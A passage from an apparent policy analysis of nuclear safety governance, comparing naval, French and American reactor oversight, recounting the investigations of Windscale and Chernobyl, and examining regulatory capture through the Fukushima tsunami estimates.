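Military discipline probably helps too. The Navy selects its crews, controls their training and can order them to another ship. Looser cost limits may help as well. A warship doesn't sell electricity, so no competitor can undercut it. Mueller and colleagues argue that rehearsals and special tools also reduce the cost of radioactive work. That may be true of many jobs, but a power company would still struggle to pay for the Navy's whole system.

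The Soviet navy also had small reactors, military discipline and central command. In 1961 a coolant leak aboard the submarine K-19 exposed the crew to intense radiation, and eight died within weeks. In 1985 a reactor exploded during refuelling at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, killing ten people. The three conditions together therefore do not guarantee safety. The American programme's training, engineering and willingness to delay ships probably account for part of its better record, and another government could centralise its industry without reproducing any of them.

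### One operator and a separate regulator in France

France also has one operator, the state-owned utility EDF, but the regulator is separate. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) covers the 58 reactors EDF then had at 19 sites. Most belong to one of three standard groups, which produce about 900, 1,300 or 1,450 megawatts of electricity per reactor. The regulator, ASN, sets technical standards and inspects the plants. It merged with the state's radiation research institute in 2025.

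This structure should make it easier to learn from mistakes. Operators have to declare a significant event to ASN within 48 business hours and propose a severity rating, but ASN decides the final rating, as EDF explains in its *Universal Registration Document 2022*. These reports are partly meant to reveal weaknesses that several reactors share, which EDF can then correct across a whole series.

The safety France has gained from standard designs and a single owner is hard to measure, because there is no comparable French industry with varied designs and many owners. France's reactors are also not fully standardised. The larger ones report more significant events than the 900-megawatt ones, which Bizet and colleagues consider consistent with the larger reactors' greater technical complexity.

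The weakness of standard designs became obvious in late 2021. During a ten-yearly inspection of Civaux 1, one of the four 1,450-megawatt reactors, EDF found cracks in pipes connected to the main cooling circuit. The pipes belong to the safety injection system, which supplies emergency water to the core after a leak. A break there could cause a leak and damage part of the system meant to deal with it.

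The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension slowly cracks in a corrosive environment, in this case hot reactor water. Engineers had not expected it in this type of stainless steel pipe. They later found that a main factor was the layout of the pipes, which left water of different temperatures in contact with the metal. Reactors with the same layout were therefore likely to have the same problem.

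EDF shut down all four reactors of the type and then found similar cracks in the 1,300-megawatt series. By May 2022 it had 12 reactors out of service because of confirmed or suspected cracking. Its French nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, partly because the pandemic had delayed other maintenance. France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in about four decades. In March 2023 a crack at Penly 1 was rated 2 on the seven-level accident scale, according to Laka's *Europe*, an incident list from a Dutch nuclear energy archive. The crack had gone through 23 millimetres of a 27-millimetre pipe wall.

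The episode is a real case of the common-cause problem. EDF found the cracks before any pipe broke, so the direct harm was lost electricity rather than radiation. Replacement power can still cause deaths. If gas plants had made up the whole 82 terawatt-hour drop, their average death rate of 2.8 per terawatt-hour would imply about 230 deaths. The actual number is uncertain, because only part of the drop came from the cracks and gas did not replace all of it.

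Standard designs also helped with the repair. Once EDF understood which pipes were vulnerable, it knew where to look in the sister reactors and could plan to replace the same sections in each.

Several companies could have bought the same design, so single ownership was not the cause. But it put the state in a difficult position as the owner of a company losing billions of euros while the country was short of electricity. ASN could still insist on inspections and repairs before a reactor restarted. If the same ministry had owned the plants and commanded the inspectors, it would have had a strong reason to accept weaker evidence that the pipes were safe.

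### When American plants changed hands

The best causal evidence about owners comes from the United States. From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and about half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power on the open market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety had improved, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it to make money.

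The study concerns a change in how reactor owners made money. A utility with regulated prices could often pass the cost of an outage on to its customers, whereas a company in a competitive market had to bear the loss. The study does not compare public with private ownership, because most of the utilities that gave up their reactors were already owned by private investors, and some transferred a reactor to a subsidiary.

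Hausman used a method called difference in differences. It compares the change at the transferred reactors with the change over the same period at the others:

effect = (transferred after − transferred before) − (others after − others before).

Suppose yearly incidents fell from 1.0 to 0.6 per reactor at transferred plants and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the rest. The new ownership would be credited with a reduction of 0.1, not 0.4, because incidents also fell by 0.3 at the plants that weren't transferred. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the transfers. Their safety records were similar beforehand, and the timing of the transfers depended mainly on state electricity laws rather than on plant safety.

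An earlier version of the study, in Hausman's dissertation *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), covers 103 reactors. She estimated these changes:

| Measure | Change after transfer | Change for a given output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% | −42% |
| Collective worker dose | −25% | Larger fall, imprecise |
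| Average worker dose | −18% | Larger fall, imprecise |

The second column adjusts for the transferred reactors running more of the time, which gave them more opportunity for something to go wrong. The estimates in the first column are imprecise, but for unplanned shutdowns and enforcement actions, the 95 percent confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about 6 percent. After the adjustment for output, the falls in those two measures are statistically significant at the 5 percent level or better, while the evidence on fires is weaker.

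The likely reason is that an owner loses a lot of money when a reactor is idle. Hausman cites operating costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel plants. If fossil-fuel plants set the market price, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses a margin of about $450,000 for each day it is idle. Maintenance that prevents a sudden shutdown is therefore good for both profits and safety.

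Safety and electricity output do not always improve together. Better guards or safer storage of used fuel cost money without producing more electricity, and Hausman's measures might miss a decline in either. They also cannot directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. She found no sign that the new owners hid more problems. Violations for withholding information or punishing employees who raised concerns were less common after the transfers, although both were too rare for a firm conclusion.

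The incentive also depends on the plant being worth running. Hausman (2014) noted in a London School of Economics blog post that the fleet was ageing and that some plants might have trouble staying profitable. An owner who expects to close a reactor in two years has less reason to replace a worn pump. The NRC supervised both groups throughout, so the study does not support relying on the profit motive without a regulator.

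### Fewer and larger operators

The transfers also concentrated ownership of reactors in fewer companies. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, reported that the three largest owners controlled a third of US nuclear capacity. They associated deregulation and consolidation with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service. In their 2011 working paper, they valued the improvement at about $2.5 billion a year.

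Hausman's results make it less likely that shorter outages reflect rushed maintenance, because unplanned shutdowns, fires and enforcement actions would tend to rise if companies were skipping necessary work.

Size can help an operator. Hausman mentions a newspaper account in which Entergy, one of the large new owners, flew a specialist and his equipment between plants on the company jet to repair a generator. A company with many reactors also has more to lose from an accident that leads regulators to examine all of them. But consolidation, competition and new management arrived together, so these studies cannot separate the benefit of size from that of the profit motive.

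The comparisons suggest that operators can gain much of the benefit of size without a national monopoly. Three companies that each run a tenth of the fleet can afford specialists and share spare parts. The regulator can also compare them with other operators, which it could not do with a monopoly.

### Peer review after Three Mile Island

Before 1979, American utilities lacked a reliable way to warn each other, which is partly why the lesson of Davis-Besse never reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. When a light in the control room there went out, operators thought the relief valve had closed, but it meant only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped. The valve stayed open for more than two hours.

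The industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. According to Hausman, the companies had realised that an accident at one plant could close all of them. INPO collects reports of operating problems and sends its members the lessons. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant. They watch people at work, question them and compare the plant with the best practice elsewhere. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5, where 1 is the best.

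The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. Managers of a poorly performing plant therefore face pressure from people whose opinion they value. Confidentiality also makes staff more willing to speak openly. But local residents and outside researchers can't check whether the grades are fair or whether a plant has acted on the advice.

The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Liability to the public is covered separately under the Price-Anderson Act, which as of 2010 required each company to buy $375 million of private cover. If an accident cost more, the owners of all 104 reactors would share the next part of the bill, up to about $112 million per reactor, or about $11.6 billion in total. The owner of ten reactors could owe more than $1.1 billion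 for another company's accident, so it had good reason to care how other companies ran their plants.

Peer pressure can still fail, as it did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO repeatedly criticised the plant during the 1980s, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not correct the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a severe assessment of its management, and senior executives left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the reactors were shut down and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them.

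INPO therefore provides some of the benefits of central control, such as common standards and shared warnings, to an industry with many owners. But its members fund it, and it cannot close a plant. Without a regulator that can close plants, a company could ignore advice it finds too expensive.

### Whether inspection makes plants safer

Three Mile Island also changed government inspection. Inspectors based in regional offices had spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to GAO. Trials of on-site inspectors had begun in 1974, and the accident sped up the programme. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* recounts that every operating plant had at least one on-site inspector by 1981. The NRC says each plant now has at least two, who make checks every day.

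A single national regulator can still provide uneven oversight. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the NRC tends to send less experienced inspectors to plants farther from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. The researchers equate this with $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry, but the measured effect is small, and training scores are only an indirect sign of how staff would perform in an accident.

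Bizet and colleagues studied the local commissions that monitor each nuclear plant in France. A 2006 law made these commissions compulsory. At least half of a commission's members are local elected officials, and the rest come from environmental groups, plant workers' unions and the local public. The commissions question plant managers and inform residents. Their yearly budgets ranged from about €5,000 to more than €190,000, so some could hire independent experts while others could do little more than hold meetings.

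A council might give more money to a commission that watches a troublesome plant, so comparing budgets with reported incidents would mislead. The researchers therefore looked for budget changes unrelated to the plants. French departments, the local authorities that help fund the commissions, sometimes collect more or less revenue than they forecast. Departments that collected more than forecast tended to give their commissions more money two years later. The researchers used this variation to estimate the effect of closer monitoring between 2008 and 2015.

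Better-funded commissions led plants to report a larger number of significant events. This could mean that plants had become less safe or managers more honest. Managers can't hide automatic shutdowns, because the reactor stops producing electricity, and these did not change significantly. Neither did the output lost to unplanned stops and extended maintenance. Unplanned use of emergency systems fell slightly. The most plausible explanation is that managers reported more of what was already happening. An extra €2,000 a year for a commission increased compliance with the reporting rules by about 1 percent.

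*The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (2020), a later version with records going back to 1978, again found better reporting and little or no direct effect on safety. Better reports might still prevent accidents in the long run if EDF uses them to correct a fault at other plants. A study that matches each plant to its local commission would miss that benefit, because the whole fleet would share it.

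These findings make French incident counts difficult to interpret. According to ASN, sites with reactors and other large nuclear installations reported 1,124 significant events in 2024, compared with 1,172 in 2019. It rated none of the events at these sites level 3 or higher from 2019 through 2024. Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, pointed to a rise of more than 30 percent in level 1 events since 2017. The rise could be a warning about safety, a result of stricter reporting or both.

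Inspectors can sometimes tell which it is by examining how a plant's operator deals with mistakes. In 2017 ASN put one EDF plant under closer supervision after eight level 1 events. Nuclear Engineering International reported that ASN had also found organisational failings and a decline in the quality of EDF's answers about the incidents. A regulator inside EDF might have noticed the same problems, but it would have had to criticise its own employer.

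### Which kind of central control each comparison tests

| Comparison | Who runs the plants | Who regulates them | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy and commercial plants | One office, or many companies | The same office, or the NRC | All roles in one body, along with small reactors and military conditions |
| EDF | One state-owned company | A separate regulator | A single operator with standard designs |
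| US plants before and after transfer | Utilities, then competitive companies | The NRC throughout | Competition and larger operators |
| INPO | Many companies | The NRC throughout | Common standards without common ownership |
| French local commissions | EDF throughout | ASN throughout | Outside scrutiny of a single operator |

The American transfers provide the strongest causal evidence because the reactors that stayed with their utilities are a comparison group. But the transfers moved plants between companies, not to the state. The naval and French cases are closer to central control in the usual sense, though neither has a comparison group that differs only in who is in charge. None of the five cases shows what happens when political leaders command a civilian regulator. During the periods studied, the NRC and ASN could both order a plant to stop, and the naval director has an eight-year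 term and authority set out in law.

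## What the investigations of Windscale and Chernobyl found

A reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, in October 1957, and another exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. In both countries the state owned the reactors, ran them and decided whether they were safe, so the accidents are evidence of how central control works without an independent regulator. Both governments first published an incomplete account, and outsiders could compare it with a fuller record only years later.

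### The fire at Windscale

Britain built the two Windscale reactors, known as piles, to make plutonium for atomic bombs. Each was a block of about 2,000 tonnes of graphite with uranium fuel in horizontal channels. To cool the fuel, fans blew air past it and up a tall chimney. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, a state body, ran the piles, and no outside inspector checked its work.

Graphite slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. When the neutrons hit the graphite, they also knock carbon atoms out of place, which stores energy in it. This is called Wigner energy, after the physicist who predicted it. In 1952 some of it escaped unexpectedly and heated a pile that was shut down. After that, staff periodically released the energy by warming the graphite until the atoms began to slip back into place. The heat this gave off spread the release through the block.

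On 7 October 1957 the operators shut down Pile 1 for a Wigner release. That evening they turned off the fans and ran the reactor at low power to warm the graphite, according to a reference article from EBSCO. By the next morning some thermometers showed the core cooling. The operators feared the release was dying out, so they heated the core again at 11:05. But the thermometers were positioned for normal running, and other parts of the graphite were hotter. The second heating probably burst a fuel can, and the exposed uranium began to burn.

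Nobody realised that the pile was on fire until 10 October, when workers opened a channel and saw the fuel glowing red. They pushed fuel out of nearby channels with poles and tried carbon dioxide without success. The next day they put the fire out by pumping in water and cutting off the air. Filters in the chimney caught much of the radioactive dust but let most of the iodine through, and officials banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Later calculations suggest that the release would eventually cause around 100 cancer deaths, too few to detect.

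Demand for bomb material had reduced the margin for error. Engineers had trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans so that the metal absorbed fewer neutrons. They had loaded cartridges of a lithium-magnesium alloy, which burns easily, to make tritium for a hydrogen bomb. They had also run the piles for longer between Wigner releases, so more energy built up in the graphite.

### The Penney inquiry and what Britain published

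A member of Parliament asked for an independent committee, but Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, shows that the Authority had already appointed its own with the approval of the prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Its chairman, Sir William Penney, had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb. One member was deputy director of the Authority's research centre at Harwell, and two others were on its panel of engineering consultants. The committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits in nine days, according to the abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The University of Cambridge's *The Windscale Incident* gives the length of the transcript of the evidence as 234 pages.

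The committee criticised its own organisation. It blamed the accident on the second heating, but also on poor instruments, the lack of a detailed manual for Wigner releases and an unclear division of responsibilities. In a film clip from Reuters (1957), Penney replied "It was both" when an interviewer asked whether people or equipment had failed.

Macmillan did not publish the full report. He was trying to persuade the US Congress to share nuclear weapons secrets with Britain again, and feared that the report would damage confidence in the Authority. On 8 November he presented Parliament with a shorter account in a White Paper, an official government document. He said that it tried to give "as complete a picture as we can of all the relevant facts", according to Hansard. In 1986 a member asked when the full report had come out, and the minister's answer listed the White Papers of 1957 and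 1958 (Hansard, 1986). The full report became public in January 1988, after 30 years.

The 1958 White Paper recommended restarting the second pile with better instruments (Hansard, 1958), but the pile never ran again. A more lasting change came in 1959, when Parliament required a licence for reactors outside the Authority, and a new inspectorate in the Ministry of Power began to oversee them. The inspectors were separate from the operators but belonged to the ministry responsible for electricity supply. The Authority's own sites, including Windscale, were exempt.

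### The reactor at Chernobyl

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. They also used graphite to slow neutrons, but their coolant was water, which boiled as it rose through vertical tubes around the fuel. The water's main effect on neutrons is to absorb them. If more of it turns to steam, more neutrons are left to split uranium, so the power rises and boils more water. Engineers call this effect a positive void coefficient because they call steam bubbles voids.

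Each generation of neutrons in a reactor is *k* times as large as the one before, so the power is steady when *k* = 1. The danger depends on how far *k* exceeds 1. A small share of the neutrons, *β*, which is well under 1 percent, emerges seconds later than the rest. If *k* exceeds 1 by less than *β*, the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so operators have time to respond. If it exceeds 1 by more than *β*, the power can multiply many times within seconds.

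A total loss of cooling water in an RBMK with well-used fuel would raise *k* by four to five times *β*, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. A Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg found in 1991 that the designers had expected a rise of only about twice *β*, followed by a fall that would shut the reactor down. INSAG-7 reprints the commission's investigation. It came from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

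The void effect also grew as operators got more energy from each load of fuel. A new RBMK contained extra absorbers, which staff removed as the fuel aged. At Leningrad's first reactor, the effect went from slightly negative with 211 of these absorbers to +5.1 *β* with 32, and Chernobyl's Unit 4 had one left.

The emergency shutdown system was also flawed. Most of the control rods had a neutron-absorbing section above a graphite one. When operators pulled a rod all the way up, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel, and the reaction there sped up because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. At 0.4 metres per second, the rod took about three seconds to push out this water and 18 seconds to insert fully.

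The danger came from many rods starting at the top together. Operators tracked the "operating reactivity margin", a measure of how much control-rod absorption was still in the core, expressed as a number of rods. The rules required them to shut down if it fell to 15. Calculations after the accident showed what pressing the emergency button would do at different margins:

| Margin | Effect of the emergency rods |
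|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strong braking |
| About 15 rods | Weak braking, less than *β* in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Reaction speeds up for the first eight seconds |

Staff thought of the margin as a way to keep the power evenly spread through the very large core. The designers had not told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The equipment that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

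### The test and the explosion

The Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test. If the plant lost its outside power supply, the turbine would keep spinning for a while, and engineers wanted to use that energy to drive the cooling pumps, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Unit 4 had entered service in December 1983 without this test. Soviet rules did not require the plant's managers to get approval for the test from the designers or the regulator.

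| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators start to reduce power |
| 14:00 | They disconnect the emergency core cooling; Kiev's grid controller asks for a delay, and the reactor stays at half power |
| 23:10 | They resume the reduction |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power falls from about 500 to 30 megawatts of heat during a switch between control systems |
| 01:03 | Power steadies at 200 megawatts; the plan was 700 |
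| 01:23:04 | The test begins, and four of the eight main pumps start to slow |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms indicate that power is rising too fast |
| 01:23:49 | A pressure alarm indicates a burst fuel channel |
| 01:24 | Severe shocks; the rods stop before reaching the bottom |

The drop in power at 00:28 made the reactor much harder to control. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up for hours after power falls. To compensate, the operators withdrew more and more rods, until the margin was down to eight. They did not have this figure, which specialists calculated from a magnetic tape after the accident. The operators were also running all eight pumps instead of the usual six. The water entering the core was only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power would produce a lot of steam.

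For 36 seconds the test caused no rise in power. Then the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons that the Shteynberg commission could not establish. As the control rods moved down, the reaction weakened at the top of the core and strengthened at the bottom. One set of calculations in INSAG-7 put the power after 6.5 seconds at 31 or 64 times the starting level, depending on small differences in the initial conditions. That would be roughly two to four times the reactor's full power, concentrated in its lower part.

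At Chernobyl, some of the fuel broke up and burst the tubes holding it. The space around the core could withstand the steam from no more than two burst tubes. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, which tore the remaining tubes and jammed the control rods about halfway down. As the water turned to steam throughout the core, the void effect drove the power up further.

The exact trigger is not certain. The Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for the RBMK, compared 13 explanations with the instrument records and found that only the rod effect fitted. The institute that designed the reactor calculated that the rods alone would not have destroyed the fuel, and suggested that something else, such as a pump failure, had contributed. INSAG thought the rods were probably decisive, but did not think the question had to be settled, because several of the reactor's weaknesses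 could have caused a similar accident.

### From operator error to faulty design

In May 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to give the IAEA information about the accident, and Soviet experts presented their account in Vienna that August. INSAG then wrote the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, as an agreed report with them. The Soviet account blamed an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the plant's staff. INSAG found this plausible and did not develop alternatives, although it warned that some details would probably prove wrong. INSAG-7 revised several of the main charges:

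| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Staff broke a ban on running below 700 megawatts | There was no ban |
| They broke the rules by disconnecting emergency cooling | The chief engineer could allow this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | The rules allowed it, and that shutdown might have destroyed the reactor earlier |
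| They let the rod margin fall too low | True, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

In Vienna, the Soviet experts had not mentioned the flaw in the rods. Western analysts appear to have been the first to suggest it publicly, after they failed to reproduce the explosion from the Soviet data. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. Yet on 1 May 1986, within a week of the accident, Volkov, a specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, had blamed the rods and the void effect in a letter to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov. He wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. In June, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a government scientific council, which gave little attention to calculations that implicated the reactor's design. The Shteynberg commission concluded that these meetings led to the one-sided account in Vienna.

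Like Soviet officials, Western nuclear specialists had reasons to prefer operator error as the explanation. They wanted to assure the public that an accident like Chernobyl could not happen in their own countries, and they endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

In INSAG-7, INSAG still called some of the operators' actions "most ill judged", above all the decision to change the test on the spot when they could not reach 700 megawatts. The IAEA says in its description of the report that INSAG stands by its general conclusions from 1986. A Soviet court had jailed Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test. He thought that even the revised report contained errors, and in Nuclear Engineering International he disputed the claim that a high flow of water had made the core unstable.

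The case Shteynberg's commission made against the design does not depend on excusing Chernobyl's staff, though he had worked there and may have been sympathetic to them. The commission described how an RBMK at full power, with a permitted margin of 26 rods, could reduce its power automatically after an electrical fault. About an hour later, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 rods, and an attempt to shut the reactor down could have caused the same disaster, even if no operator had broken a rule.

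### Who knew about the danger

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel ruptured at Leningrad's first RBMK and released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. A commission under the ministry responsible for the reactor's design understood that the reactor's characteristics had caused the rupture, and in 1976 it recommended urgent work on the emergency shutdown system. But according to the investigation in INSAG-7, nobody told the people in charge of RBMK plants the real causes.

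The rod flaw appeared in measurements at the end of 1983, when staff started up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The Kurchatov Institute called the effect extremely dangerous and recommended a redesign. This time, the chief designer told every RBMK plant that he intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 and keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. He never imposed the limit, and it might not have been enough anyway, since it would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods. Many specialists assumed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

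Less than a month and a half after the Chernobyl explosion, the authorities announced the main safety changes. One was to adjust the upper stops so that the rods stayed 1.2 metres inside the core, which removed nearly all the water beneath the graphite. At least part of the protection therefore didn't require a new reactor design. Blandford and May found that the nuclear industry has generally been quicker to adopt lessons that make plants more efficient than those that require immediate spending to prevent an uncertain disaster.

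### Central ownership, secrecy or the lack of an independent regulator

Both programmes were centrally owned and secretive, and neither had an independent regulator, so comparing the two accidents cannot separate the effects of these three factors. The decisions that led to each accident are more informative.

Secrecy contributed to Chernobyl because the operators there did not know what had happened at Leningrad. It explains less about the control rods, since the 1983 warning about them reached the plants. But outsiders worked out the rod effect once they had data, so wider publication might have exposed it before 1986. Secrecy may also have contributed to the Windscale fire, because American law had restricted the sharing of nuclear data since 1946 and British engineers had to learn much about irradiated graphite for themselves. The British government withheld the report on the fire, but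 this happened afterwards and could not have caused it.

The lack of an independent regulator explains more of what went wrong at Chernobyl. Until 1984 the Soviet nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. In 1975 it approved a safety report for Unit 4 that omitted a required list of departures from the rules. The Shteynberg commission later found that the design broke nine articles of the 1974 safety regulations. A competent regulator with the power to refuse a licence could have acted on any of these breaches, and it could have closed the RBMKs in 1983 until the rods were fixed. The regulator was formally separated from the ministry in 1984, but this was not enough to get the rods fixed in the two years before the accident.

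The case against central ownership itself is weaker. Central ownership let the same ministry design a reactor and control its regulator, and the state wanted cheap electricity from the plants. But private owners want output too, and private American companies also failed to pass on the warning from Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island. In France, EDF, which was state-owned but had a separate regulator, shut down reactors with cracked pipes. Soviet ownership was also divided, with one ministry responsible for the RBMK's design and another for running Chernobyl. INSAG blamed poor communication between operating organisations for the failure to learn from Leningrad, and a single operator with good internal reporting might have done better.

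Britain's response to Windscale is a rough test of the same point, because Britain changed the regulation of its power reactors but kept them in state ownership. The state electricity boards ran reactors for decades without an accident on that scale. But their reactors were cooled with carbon dioxide instead of air, so the inspectorate was not the only reason for this record. The partial fuel melt near Dumfries in 1967 happened at one of the Authority's exempt sites, but one case is only weak evidence that the inspectorate made a difference.

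A defender of central control could fairly object to using Chernobyl against every state-owned industry, because Soviet practice is a poor guide to a centralised system with open reporting. EDF's handling of the cracks supports this objection. We also cannot infer from Chernobyl how often a centralised system would fail if its engineers could publish their concerns and its inspectors could stop a reactor.

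But open reporting is hard to guarantee when the owner controls the information. Britain had a free press and an elected parliament in 1957, but its government withheld the full Windscale report for 30 years. The 1983 warning shows that circulating information is not enough if nobody has both the authority and the will to act on it. A state-owned industry would therefore need laws requiring it to report faults to people its owner does not control, and those people would need the power to close its plants.

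## What investigations of weak or captured regulators found

Inspectors with the power to close a plant may hesitate to use it, and the companies they inspect have good reason to encourage this. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise, while a large public with little at stake per person will not. Suppose a safety rule would cost one company $100 million and be worth $20 to each of 10 million residents. The residents would gain twice what the company lost, but few would spend a day fighting for $20, and the company could afford lobbyists for years.

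Stigler wrote about economic rules, such as weight limits for trucks and licences for trades. Established businesses often want more of these rules because they keep competitors out. Nuclear safety rules mostly cost existing operators money, so a captured nuclear regulator would be more likely to weaken its rules or enforce them late.

### How to recognise capture

Companies can influence a regulator without bribing anyone. An inspector who hopes to work for an operator may avoid offending it, a problem known as the revolving door. A regulator with few specialists depends on the operator's data and calculations. Engineers on both sides may have studied together and share a belief that the technology is safe, so a critic's warning sounds ignorant to them. Operators can also complain to the politicians who set the regulator's budget.

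These pressures make capture possible, but a regulator may also be lenient by mistake or because the operator is right. Mistakes should go in both directions, so a regulator that is merely incompetent will sometimes demand too much. The industry wanted the NRC to drop ALARA, but the agency's proposal to do so does not by itself prove capture, because the agency gave reasons that outsiders can examine.

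Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They call regulation captured when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Their test requires a researcher who alleges capture to define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry sought the change and plausibly caused much of it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good but less than it should.

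The test is hard to pass because private persuasion leaves few records, so a case that fails it may still involve capture.

### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built four of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, including the three that later melted, on ground about 10 metres above the sea. Its estimates of the highest tsunami changed several times:

| Year | Basis | Height in metres |
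|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Original licence | 3.1 |
| 2002 | Method of Japan's civil engineering society | 5.7 |
| 2008 | TEPCO's trial calculation from a government earthquake forecast | Up to 15.7 |
| 2009 | Update of the official estimate | 6.1 |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 14 to 15 |

In 2002 a government panel of seismologists warned that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. By 2006 TEPCO and the regulator knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. In 2008 a calculation based on the panel's forecast gave a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. TEPCO's managers responded by asking the civil engineering society to study the method further, and they built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

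Japan's former nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to check NISA's work.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission. Its ten members included a seismologist, two lawyers, two doctors and a local resident, and they held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*. They concluded that NISA's relationship with TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture. They called the accident man-made and blamed it on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", in a passage that beSpacific's *Report* reproduces. They traced the root causes to the organisations and the regulatory system rather than to the competence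 of individuals.

The commission also found that in the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission had considered whether plants should be able to survive a long loss of all power, decided that they need not, and asked the operators to draft the justification. The power companies' federation lobbied against binding rules on severe accidents, partly because new rules might have implied that existing plants were unsafe and helped people suing to close them.

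### Other explanations for Fukushima

The Japanese government held a separate inquiry through the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. Its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) covers the regulators in one chapter and TEPCO's competence, the emergency response and international safety standards in others. The committee criticised how TEPCO's staff handled the emergency cooling at two of the reactors. Better training might have limited the damage after the flood, whatever the regulator had done beforehand.

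Blandford and May emphasise the failure to learn from other countries. In 1999 a storm flooded the Le Blayais plant in France without causing a release. People described both that flood and the one at Fukushima as once-in-a-thousand-years events, but an industry that runs hundreds of reactors for decades should expect some of them. If each of 200 coastal or riverside sites had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a flood each year, one would happen somewhere every five years on average.

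Japanese courts have judged TEPCO and the state less harshly than the Diet's commission did. They acquitted TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, doubting that the 2002 forecast was reliable enough to have required closing the plant. In 2022 a majority of the Supreme Court rejected evacuees' claims against the state. The majority reasoned that a sea wall based on the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out, because the real earthquake was much stronger and sent water over parts of the site that the estimate had left dry. This weakens the claim that capture caused the accident, but watertight doors and a power supply on higher ground would have helped against water from any direction.

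The Onagawa plant, north of Fukushima Daiichi and closer to the earthquake, survived a tsunami of about 13 metres because its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it about a metre higher than that. Both plants had the same national regulators, so a cautious operator could make up for weak regulation. TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, did not take similar precautions, and the regulators did not force it to.

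### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

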